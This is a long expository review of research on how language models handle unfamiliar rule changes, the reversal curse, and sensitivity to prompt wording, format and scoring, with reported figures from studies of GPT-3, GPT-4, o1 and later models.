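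Ascending and descending order appear about equally often in text, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both, scoring 82% on one and 80% on the other. So it had no general problem with sorting backward.

Frequency does not fully explain the results. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues think GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published, may contain a different mix of documents. They used plain prompts and claim only that a rare task is harder for these models than an equally complex common one. A different prompt might still get the rare task right.

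### Answers that are unlikely as text

Accuracy also depends on how probable the correct answer is. McCoy and colleagues started with 100 ordinary news sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They swapped in unlikely words, for example by having dogs climb a jungle, and then shuffled the word order as well. When each letter had been shifted 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one.

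Both tasks have exactly one correct answer, so how common that answer is in text should not matter. McCoy and colleagues explain why it does with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common that answer is as text. In a cipher, the first term is zero for every wrong answer, so the second should have no effect. But a model only approximates the first term. Suppose it rates the correct sentence as fitting ten times as well as a wrong one that is 50 times as common in text. The wrong sentence then comes out five times as probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it calculated these terms separately, not that it actually does.

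The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with a shift cipher that moves each letter 13 places, it got 21% of the likely sentences right and 11% of the unlikely ones.

### The same tests on OpenAI's o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested it on many of the same tasks and found that the large gaps between common and rare versions were gone. o1 joined first letters with 100% accuracy and second letters with 99.9%, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4. It also scored similarly on both versions of the cipher, Pig Latin, sorting and arithmetic tasks.

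When a model gets nearly everything right on an easy test, the test won't show whether one version of a task is harder for it. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks more difficult. In one, every word in a list began with "i," so o1 had to compare later letters, and it again sorted much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the other, which used ciphers, o1 did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the answer was a likely sentence, but worse with 12 than with 13 when the answer was less likely.

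o1 was also still less accurate when the correct answer was improbable. Across its cipher messages, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The number of tokens o1 produced before answering is another measure of difficulty. It used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms and the rarer cipher than on the common versions of these tasks, though its accuracy was nearly the same. A user who saw only the answers would conclude that the rare and common versions were equally easy for it.

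### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

A drop in accuracy shows that something didn't carry over, but it doesn't show what. Two groups of researchers disagreed about what didn't carry over in letter-string analogies. In a typical puzzle, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. The last letter moves up by one, so the answer is i j k m. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve these and other analogies about as well as people.

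Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might be repeating patterns from its training data. They scrambled the alphabet and sometimes had letters move by two places instead of one. In one of their alphabets, which begins x y l k w b f z t n j r, the letter after k is w, so x y l k changes to x y l w, and f z t n changes to f z t j. If the last letter moves by two places, the answers are x y l b and f z t r. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on such problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found the same with their own scrambled alphabets in early 2024. Both pairs took this as a sign that the models' success depended on familiar material.

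Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, accepted that the models did worse but offered a different explanation. To solve a puzzle in a scrambled alphabet, a solver has to work out each letter's position in the list, and language models of that time were bad at counting. The researchers tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and it mostly used the code to look up letter positions. This version did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did clearly worse.

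In the human data, 99 people solved problems with steps of one and another 97 solved problems with steps of two. People also found steps of two harder. Webb and colleagues add that about 46% of GPT-4's mistakes followed a simpler but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the pattern in many of these puzzles, but it does not isolate counting as the cause of the failures. GPT-4 was told to give only the answer when it worked without code, but with code it could also write out its reasoning and usually did, which may explain some of the improvement. The test with code also used only 120 problems, so it could have missed a moderate difference between GPT-4 and people.

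A comprehension check can help separate the two explanations. In a later study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) compared people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several altered alphabets. Following Wu and colleagues, they also asked the models for the letter just after or just before a given one. If a model can do this but fails a puzzle that moves only one letter at a time, the failure must come from something other than finding the next letter.

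The two explanations predict different failures. If models fail because they count poorly, they should also fail at other tasks that depend on exact positions, but succeed at new analogies that don't. If they only recognize familiar analogies, they should fail at many kinds of unfamiliar ones. Webb and colleagues support the counting explanation with a digit puzzle they invented for their original study, on which GPT-3 did better than people. But GPT-4 failed in the room with the turned compass, where there was nothing to count, so counting can't account for every failure under a changed rule.

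Webb and colleagues also argue, more generally, that a puzzle which seems to test one skill in people may test two in a model, and that the model may have only one of them. For example, any adult who can solve letter analogies can count to 26, so designers of analogy tests for people can assume that the people taking them can count.

### Whether people do worse too

People also slow down and make mistakes when a rule changes, such as when they drive on the other side of the road. A model that becomes less accurate after a rule change might therefore be no different from people in this respect.

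Wu and colleagues reply that people may do worse in a hurry, but not necessarily when they have time to think and check their work. This is plausible for base-9 addition, but they offer it as a hypothesis and did not test people on their tasks. Webb and colleagues did test people, and their results support both sides to some extent. Larger steps were harder for both people and GPT-4, but people still did better than GPT-4 did without code.

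Ciphers answer the objection better. Many people have never decoded a message with a shift of either 13 or 2, and the procedure is the same for both. Practice could explain why a person adds better in base 10 than in base 9, but not why someone new to ciphers would manage shifts of 1 and 3 and fail at 2.

The results for o1 look more human on second-letter acronyms. It worked for longer on these and got almost everything right, which is what Wu and colleagues expect of a person with enough time. It also worked for longer on improbable cipher messages, but still made many more mistakes than on probable ones.

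For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, how far its accuracy drops matters more than whether people's accuracy drops too. Suppose people's accuracy fell from 98% in base 10 to 90% in base 9. A manager who expected a similar drop from GPT-4 would have underestimated it by about 50 percentage points.

### Changed rules and "what if" questions

Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for a different kind of question, such as "If the driver had braked, would the car have hit the wall?" This question changes one event but keeps the ordinary laws of the world, and answering it requires knowing what causes what. Base-9 addition changes a rule and requires following a known procedure under the new rule.

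Wu and colleagues distinguish changing a rule from asking "what if" questions about events. They cite studies in which GPT-3 and earlier models struggled with such questions, and a 2023 study in which newer models did better. A high score on this kind of "counterfactual" benchmark is weak evidence that a model can handle changed rules, because a model that knows a great deal about cars and walls might still place furniture wrongly when north becomes south. Rewording a question without changing its meaning, or changing the names and numbers in a school mathematics problem, is also different, because the rules stay the same.

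### Tests of later reasoning models

Developers usually test whether reinforcement learning has improved a reasoning model by giving it problems it has not seen. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that such tests may show little about how far the skill extends. They trained small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on the test questions, which would normally be cheating.

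They measure the benefit of cheating as a share of the cheating model's score:

gap = (score after training on the test − score after normal training) / score after training on the test

On MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, the larger model scored 68.8% before this training, 74.04% after normal training, and 74.00% after training on the test itself. The relative gap between the last two scores is −0.05%, essentially zero. With ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions, the corresponding two scores were 42.0% and 64.2%, a relative gap of about 35%.

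The model did as well on new problems as on those it had practiced, but the new problems came from the same source, so this result can only show that success carries over within that source. Chen and colleagues also changed the difficulty and the subject matter, and added counterfactual tests meant to distinguish reasoning from memorization. They report that the trained models struggled with all of these changes despite their strong benchmark scores. These were small models based on a 2024 release, so their results are weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026. Larger models can have a related problem, though. Claude Opus 4.6 acted on conditions that Li and colleagues had removed from everyday scenarios.

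Many of the failures from 2023 have disappeared. The o1 model showed no gap between first-letter and second-letter acronyms, between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical sorting, or between the two temperature-like formulas. GPT-4 could handle scrambled alphabets about as well as people once it could run code. McCoy and colleagues did not test o1 on the tasks from Wu and colleagues, but a current reasoning model would probably get nearly all two-digit sums in base 9 right, and one that can run code can convert between bases exactly.

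The effect of improbable answers lasted longer. It was still large in o1, which decoded one cipher 92% of the time when the message was an ordinary sentence but much less often when the message was improbable. To find out whether a newer model still has this weakness, someone would have to test it on messages that hardly anyone would write.

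## The reversal curse and facts learned in one direction

A language model has the reversal curse if training it on "A is B" does not enable it to answer questions that require "B is A." *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) found that models fine-tuned on a fact in one order could not answer questions that required the other order. Such questions hardly count as separate tasks, because the same fact answers both. For example, anyone who knows that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can answer both "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" and "Who was the first woman in space?"

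People regard the two questions as one piece of knowledge because "is" states an identity here. Anyone who knows that Tereshkova is the first woman in space can tell, without further information, that the first woman in space is Tereshkova. Relations with an obvious inverse, such as parent and child, can also be reversed, but not every sentence of the form "A is B" can, since "John is tall" can't be turned into "tall is John." *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by the relation: a model that has learned how A is related to B should be able to recover A when given B and the inverse relation.

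### Invented facts tested in both directions

Berglund and colleagues needed facts that no model could have seen in either order, so they had GPT-4 make up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed "A Journey Through Time," and Uriah Hawthorne, who composed "Abyssal Melodies." The training documents always put the name first for 30 facts and the description first for another 30. Each of these facts came in 30 wordings that kept the order. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible.

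The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, on these documents and then asked it about the one-way facts in new wordings. These results are for its largest version.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to strict scoring, because an answer had to match exactly, which is harder with a long description than with a name. Strict scoring less easily explains the zeros. Someone who had seen this model produce the right name from a description 97% of the time would reasonably have expected it to describe the same people when given their names.

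A model that answers wrongly may still have learned something, if training made the right name more likely but not the most likely. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name, given the description, with that of a random name from the same data. In one run of the largest GPT-3, both averaged roughly 3 in 100,000. Across 12 runs with four sizes of model, the right name was slightly less likely than the random one in 11, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The test therefore found no evidence that training on a fact in one direction helped the models recall it in the other.

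The failure persisted with other training settings, a model from Meta's Llama family, and a dataset of 40,000 documents. It also appeared when the training data contained instructions instead of facts. Llama models trained on "Answer [question] with [answer]" gave the required answer to new questions over 80% of the time, but those trained on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]" did so less than 7% of the time. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found the same failure in models they trained from scratch, so it is not limited to fine-tuning.

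### Celebrities and their parents

To test whether the effect also occurs with real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, giving 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then gave it each parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though they counted a success if any of ten tries was right. (A chart in the paper gives 28%, apparently the average over single tries.) For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name.

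The two percentages are calculated from different sets of pairs. The researchers asked for the child only where GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its accuracy at naming the parent was 100% on these pairs. It could not name the child in about two-thirds of them.

This evidence is weaker than that from the invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. Berglund and colleagues suspect that text about these families usually names the celebrity before the parent. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, which could make it refuse some questions. But the first Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent. Name frequency can't explain the gap either, since "Tom Cruise" is surely the more common name and should have been easier to produce.

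### Why training works in one direction

Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time.'" It predicts each token from the ones before it, so it predicts the description from the name but never has to predict the name from the description. The training update raises the probability of this description after this name. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may store information about the film with Daphne's name. Storing her name with the film as well would make sense, but it would not lower the prediction error on this sentence.

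Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analyze the curse in a much simplified model. In the simplest case, the model is a table with one weight for every ordered pair of words, and the probability that one word follows another is proportional to *e* raised to that pair's weight.

Suppose a model has four words, "Daphne," "Uriah," "director" and "composer," and every weight starts at 0, so each word has a 25% chance of coming next. Training once on "Daphne director" changes each weight in Daphne's row by *s*(*t* − *p*), where *s* is the step size, *p* is the word's current probability, and *t* is 1 for the word that actually came next and 0 for the others. With a step size of 4, the weight for "director" rises by 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3, and the other three fall by 4 × 0.25 = 1. The next-word probabilities are then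 as follows.

| Word given | Daphne | Uriah | director | composer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne | 1.7% | 1.7% | 94.8% | 1.7% |
| director | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The model has nearly mastered the fact in one direction, but "director" still leads to Daphne no more often than to Uriah. GPT-3 showed the same pattern with the invented celebrities. Real models do not keep a separate weight for every pair of words, so learning one direction could in principle improve the other. Zhu and colleagues prove that in a wider class of simple models it hardly does. The error in the trained direction can become arbitrarily small while the error on the reversed fact stays large, even if the model has seen every other fact in both directions. From the same analysis, they predict that a model trained separately on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" will have trouble getting from A to C unless it writes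 down B on the way.

Another account starts from probability theory. The probability of a pair of words can be split up, or factorized, in two ways:

P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

Suppose half of all sentences are "Daphne director" and half are "Uriah composer." A model correctly learns that P(Daphne) = ½ and P(director | Daphne) = 1. Since "director" also occurs in half of the sentences, Bayes' rule gives P(Daphne | director) = 1 × ½ ÷ ½ = 1. The reverse answer follows from what the model has learned, but the model does not do this calculation when given "director." It uses its own estimate of P(Daphne | director), which training never corrected.

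In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) argue that the reversal curse is one case of a wider problem, which is that ordinary training teaches a model to predict the tokens of a text in only one order. A text of *D* tokens has *D*! possible orders, or over 3.6 million for ten tokens. They expect the same problem whenever a question supplies what came late in the training text and asks for what came early. For instance, a model might memorize a database of soccer players listed by name, then invent players when asked for one with a given position and nationality.

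### The same facts in the prompt

Models can still follow the logic of reversing a fact. When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt in one order and asked for it in the other, three of the four sizes of GPT-3 were right every time. The smallest was right every time in one direction and 96.7% of the time in the other. The same models scored about zero on reversing this kind of fact when it was stored in their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

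Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a full dataset of invented celebrities or placed all the documents in its prompt. They then gave the model a description and measured the probability it assigned to the right name and to three wrong ones. With the documents in the prompt, it was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, scoring well below the 25% that a model that had never seen the data would get by guessing. The fine-tuned model had learned which names can serve as answers, so it always preferred names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question.

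The contrast was smaller in their other tests. With made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon," having the facts in the prompt still helped, but less. When the facts described related categories and their properties, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts can help a model reverse a statement. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may be able to infer "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also read that eagles have wings. The curse should therefore be worst for isolated facts, such as a person's account number or birthday.

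Testing a model on facts in its prompt can mislead people about how well it will recall those facts after fine-tuning. A firm might paste in a staff directory that lists names before job titles, find that the model can look up either one from the other, and then fine-tune the model on the same directory. The test would be good evidence that the fine-tuned model can give a named person's job title, but almost no evidence that it can name the person who holds a given title.

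### Remedies

Training on reversed text as well can help, provided the reversal keeps names intact. A model trained on text with every token in reverse order learns to produce "Barrington Daphne," which doesn't answer a question that calls for "Daphne Barrington." In a simple retrieval task, Kitouni and colleagues found that models trained this way scored 0% backward, while reversing the order of the names but keeping each name intact solved the task. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to general training and reports far better results on reversal tasks for the same amount of computing.

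Training on reversed text can also make a model confuse the direction of a relation. Kitouni and colleagues tested chains in which A is related to B and B to C, but not the other way round. A model trained on reversed names, with no markers showing which text was reversed, confused the two directions 44% of the time. A model trained with markers around the reversed passages made no such errors.

Adding paraphrases to the training data helps with reversal only if some of them change the order in which the parts of a fact appear. Berglund and colleagues wrote 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order, and these did not help. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings and reversals of the training sentences, and other conclusions that follow from them, and added these to the training data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on the invented celebrities as one with the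 documents in its prompt. But such text has to be added for every fact. In later experiments, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, 2026) found that it gave no benefit on a second set of facts that had not been expanded in the same way.

A more thorough change is to stop predicting strictly from left to right. Masked diffusion language models are trained by hiding a random share of the tokens, from almost none to almost all, and predicting them from the remaining tokens on either side. Kitouni and colleagues trained a model this way on biographies of 10,000 fictional people and asked it to name people from their birth dates. It got 68% right, while a left-to-right model got none. This ability developed slowly and kept improving long after the model had mastered the forward direction.

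*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little sign that such a model stores a fact once, in a form that works both ways. The researchers trained BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words, and a version of Google's Gemma 3 that also learned from hidden words. BERT reversed 86.4% of the facts about the invented celebrities, and Gemma reversed 45.0%. Both scores fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the names, so that the models never had to predict one. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse also remained far apart, as if they were separate entries. In Gemma, a simple statistical test could not distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts, though it would have missed a more complicated link. The remedy evidently works by teaching the second direction separately.

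Left-to-right training may not rule out reversal entirely. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning data of a model with a billion parameters and raised its success on reversals from near zero to 50%. They also proved that even a very small model of the same type can learn to reverse with such data. People would still expect a reader who knows the fact to do much better than 50%.

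### Whether people have the same problem

Human memory is directional too. Few people can recite the alphabet backward as fast as forward, and psychologists have repeatedly found that people recall lists less well in reverse order. Many people have also been able to describe an actor's films but not remember the actor's name. So perhaps the models fail in a similar way to people, and we are just being unfair in expecting better.

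Berglund and colleagues accept the parallel but know of no human effect as stark as theirs. People recite the alphabet backward slowly, whereas GPT-3, when tested in reverse, was no more likely to give the right name than any other. The alphabet is also a poor comparison because people learn it by rote, and there is nothing to understand about why Q follows P. Someone who reads that Daphne Barrington directed a film understands that the film's director is Daphne Barrington. The reader may forget the name by next week but would probably pick it out of a list.

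### Large models in 2025 and 2026

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked two questions about each fact. The direct question asked for whatever the article mentions later, and the reverse question asked for whatever it mentions earlier. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, for example, one question asks for the club and the other for the band. They compared results only on facts a model had evidently stored, meaning it could supply them when given the original passage leading up to them. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning first, it recalled 82.9% of these facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reverse questions.

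A gap of 9 points is much smaller than the near-total failure of 2023, but the two tests measure different things. Berglund and colleagues controlled the order of every sentence about their celebrities, whereas Calderon and colleagues know the order in only one article. A model's training data will include thousands of other articles about Oasis, some of which surely mention the club first. More text may not close the gap entirely. Golovneva and colleagues point out that a few facts come up constantly and most come up rarely, so even trillions of tokens of training data will contain many facts in only one order. The Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, so the gap is probably wider for obscure ones.

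The disadvantage disappeared when the models could choose from four options. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one of them. A simpler possibility is that the models tested each option using the fact in the direction they had learned it. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, a model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk club and check whether the club matches, without holding the reverse association. Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which did worse than guessing, never saw the candidate names in its prompt.

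Written reasoning lets a model supply its own candidates. It reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2, so a user of GPT-5 in its ordinary reasoning mode would hardly notice the effect on facts like these. Chaudhry and colleagues studied facts that a model had seen in only one order. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented celebrities, then trained it with reinforcement learning to reason about what it had stored. Without reasoning, the model failed even with 16 tries. Reasoning helped it get some answers right, but its accuracy on a single try remained low, and well below its accuracy with the facts in its prompt.

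When asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model named one celebrity after another in its reasoning, recalled what each was known for, and rejected the architect, the hoverboard racer and the novelist. Every step went from name to description, so it never had to recall a name from a description. This works only if the right name comes up, so Chaudhry and colleagues had trained the model to produce random names from the list of 120. Trying candidates would be hopeless for a question like "Who was born on this date?" if the answer could be anyone.

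None of these experiments tested models with search tools. Search puts a document in the prompt, where even GPT-3 could reverse a fact, and Berglund and colleagues note that a simple Google search identifies the celebrities' parents. A current assistant that looks up Mary Lee Pfeiffer will therefore probably name her son, even if it couldn't have done so from its weights alone. A company that tests an assistant with search on, then deploys it offline to answer questions about facts from its own fine-tuning data, could get a very different result.

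## The same question in different words or formats

A model's answer to a question may change when only the wording or layout changes and the meaning stays the same. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. People would say it is still the same question, whereas asking for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son instead of Tom Cruise's mother changes the question. An accountant who can answer a question in an email can also answer it if the email is in capital letters.

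### Colons, spaces and capital letters

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much layout alone affects accuracy on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five worked examples, and an item for the model to label.

Sclar and colleagues treated a format as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage," a separator such as a colon, and the text itself. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same labels in the same order, even if they differ in separators, spacing, capitalization or option numbering. The researchers used only variations that are common in prompts people write, and they never replaced a label with a synonym, so it's hard to argue that any of the changes altered the meaning.

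Each row below compares two equivalent formats for one task, tested on LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. The dots stand for the text, and a slash marks a line break.

| Worse format | Accuracy | Better format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `passage:… / answer:` | 4.3% | `passage … / answer` | 82.6% |
| `Passage::… Answer::` | 7.6% | `Passage:: … Answer::` | 63.8% |
| `input:: … / output::` | 41.8% | `input::… / output::` | 61.6% |
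| `COMMENT: … ANSWER:` | 61.4% | `comment: … answer:` | 71.4% |
| `Passage : …. Answer :` | 37.2% | `PASSAGE : …. ANSWER :` | 44.1% |

In the top row, the model had to decide which of four types of stereotype a passage contained. Guessing would score about 25%, so with the colons the model must have strongly favored labels that were usually wrong. The other rows show no rule for choosing a format. Adding a space after the double colon and using capitals each helped on one task and hurt on another.

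Sclar and colleagues also made two small changes in a row and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. It did so in about a third of cases, about as often as it would if the three accuracies were in random order. So knowing that one change raised accuracy did not help predict whether the next one would.

These pairs are extreme examples. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst was 7.5 percentage points across all the models and prompts. Ten is a small sample of the possible formats, but testing hundreds on every item would take a lot of computation. Sclar and colleagues therefore wrote a search algorithm that tests each format on a few items at a time and runs more tests on those that might be the best. It then looks for the worst in the same way.

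The search covered 320 formats per task with 40,000 tests, instead of the 320,000 needed to try every format on 1,000 items. For LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model in the family, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 17.1 points, and the largest gap was 87.6. For GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.2.

Format also affected which model looked better. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in another format 14% of the time. A buyer who compared these models in only one format could therefore pick the wrong one for the format their firm would use.

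### School mathematics with new names and numbers

Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem alters it a little more than rewording does, because the calculations are different, but a pupil who understands the problem can use the same method. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school problems that need only the four basic operations, and made 50 versions of each by turning it into a template and filling in new names and numbers. They also made a set in which each problem contains an extra clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer.

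They tested 25 models, mostly small open ones. The table shows four from OpenAI and two from Microsoft's Phi-3 family.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 82.5% | 29.4% |
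| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems slightly lowered most models' accuracy, and changing the names alone had less effect than changing the numbers. One explanation is that the original problems had leaked into the training data, so the models partly remembered them. Mirzadeh and colleagues went further and suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data and could not reason logically.

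The statistical evidence for the small drops is weak. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov point out that 100 questions give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. For Phi-3-mini, which solved 85 of the originals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 91% and includes its score on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test had treated the original score as exact. When Ivanova and her colleagues accounted for its uncertainty, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant change, three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Taking the models together, they found weak evidence of an overall decline.

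They also noticed that the new problems could be harder. In one original, a child has 62 toys, but the template draws this number from 100 to 500. They estimate that arithmetic slips on this template's larger numbers would alone lower the score of one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, by 4.5 points. Its score actually fell by 5.9 points across all the problems.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the open models and allowed for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change, and larger numbers could explain half of those cases. They then rewrote the worked examples in the prompt in four ways, two of which had the model write code so that a computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant in any of the four formats. The evidence that models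 were sensitive to numbers therefore depended on the format of the prompt. Those five models may still have had a weakness, because a moderate drop is hard to detect with only 100 original questions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that anyone who truly understands a problem will solve the renamed version whenever they solve the original. The relevant measure is therefore the probability of solving the renamed version given success on the original, which should be 1. For Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, it was below 1 on some problems even when only the names changed, so harder arithmetic can't explain those failures.

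This is the right quantity for anyone relying on a model's track record, though it does not establish that models cannot reason. Average scores don't show this quantity. GPT-4o's average was almost the same on the original and new problems, which could mean that it solved the same ones both times or that new failures roughly cancelled out new successes.

### An irrelevant clause

An irrelevant clause causes much larger drops, which Ivanova and her co-authors found significant for all 25 models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

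Extra length does not explain these failures. o1-preview got 94.0% of problems right when Mirzadeh and colleagues added two clauses that affected the answer, but only 77.4% when they added one irrelevant clause. Showing Llama3-8B eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause did not help, though some weaker models did improve.

The clauses are arguably not always irrelevant, since people seldom mention a detail in a mathematics problem unless it matters. The kiwi clause seems irrelevant, because a small kiwi still counts as one kiwi. But another problem asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left out the donated items. Mirzadeh and colleagues count this as a mistake, though it is a defensible reading of an odd question.

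*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this objection on GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original study's problems with irrelevant clauses, so Opus wrote new ones. On all 945 usable problems, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then filtered the problems, keeping only the 117 whose clauses it classified as truly irrelevant. It kept one with the clause "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls" and removed one that mentioned last month's price. On the remaining 117, accuracy fell by two points at most, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

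With 117 problems, the test could easily miss a drop of two or three points, but not a drop of 30. A bigger concern is that a language model did the filtering. Clauses that mislead one model probably mislead others, so GPT-5.5 may have removed the problems that the tested models would have gotten wrong. Opus also judged the clauses and kept more of them (36%), and the drops on its selection were not distinguishable from zero either. But Opus was also one of the models being tested. Having people solve all 945 problems would be a better check, because it would show which clauses mislead people too.

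Even if the models' readings were reasonable, a user who mentions last month's price in passing may still get an answer that uses it. The post tested only added clauses, so it doesn't show how newer models respond to changes in wording or layout.

### Whether rigid scoring creates the sensitivity

A model may give the same answer to two versions of a question and still receive different scores. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities the model gives to "A," "B," "C" and "D" as the next token and count the most probable letter as its choice, without letting it write an answer. A model that would have written "The correct answer is B" may give all four letters tiny probabilities, and the most probable of them may not be B. Other tests search the reply for an exact phrase and mark a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently.

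Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from this kind of scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates per benchmark that GPT-4o wrote by paraphrasing the originals. They scored the results in the usual way, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy with the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, as the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

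Ordinary scoring software is sometimes enough without a judge. On a set of mathematics problems where the software could recognize equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable results.

The judge might have made mistakes, so Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. The verdict, right or wrong, was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of questions overall, but the figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge and only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which is fair for a model's average score but much less so for individual questions. On the hardest benchmark, changing the template changed the verdict on nearly half of the questions.

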